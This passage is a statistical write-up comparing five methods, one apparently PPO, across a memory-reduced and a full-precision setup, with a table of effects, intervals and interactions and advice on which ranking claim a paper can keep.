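Each difference within a configuration has a 95% interval of ±2.9 points, and each interaction has one of ±4.1 points. The table gives the main comparison and the gaps between neighbouring methods below it.

| Pair | Memory-reduced effect | Reference effect | Interaction |
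|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | +3 (0.1 to 5.9) | −2 (−4.9 to 0.9) | +5 (0.9 to 9.1) |
| B − C | +5 (2.1 to 7.9) | +7 (4.1 to 9.9) | −2 (−6.1 to 2.1) |
| C − D | +5 (2.1 to 7.9) | +6 (3.1 to 8.9) | −1 (−5.1 to 3.1) |
| D − E | +7 (4.1 to 9.9) | +5 (2.1 to 7.9) | +2 (−2.1 to 6.1) |

Nine of the ten method pairs have the same order in both setups, so tau is 0.8. In all nine, both intervals exclude zero. Method A ranks first in the memory-reduced setup, but B ranks first at full precision, where A scores an estimated 2 points lower.

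A tau of 0.8 alone wouldn't show that anything was wrong. If B really leads A by 2 points in the reference configuration, two repeats of the reference experiment would rank them in different orders about 14% of the time, giving the same tau. The interaction is more informative because it uses the size of the change in the gap between A and B. Its interval excludes zero, so the memory-reduced setup shifted the main comparison toward A.

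The researcher should withdraw the claim that A beats PPO. The reference runs don't establish that PPO beats A either, because the interval for their difference includes zero, so the paper can say only that their order is unresolved at full precision. It can still report that both beat C, D and E in both configurations. The interactions among the lower methods are uncertain by about 4 points, so the paper should take the sizes of the gaps between those methods from the reference runs. Any further runs should go to A and B. With 16 seeds per cell, the interval for their difference in the reference configuration would narrow to about ±1.4 points, which would be enough to confirm a 2-point lead if the estimate held.
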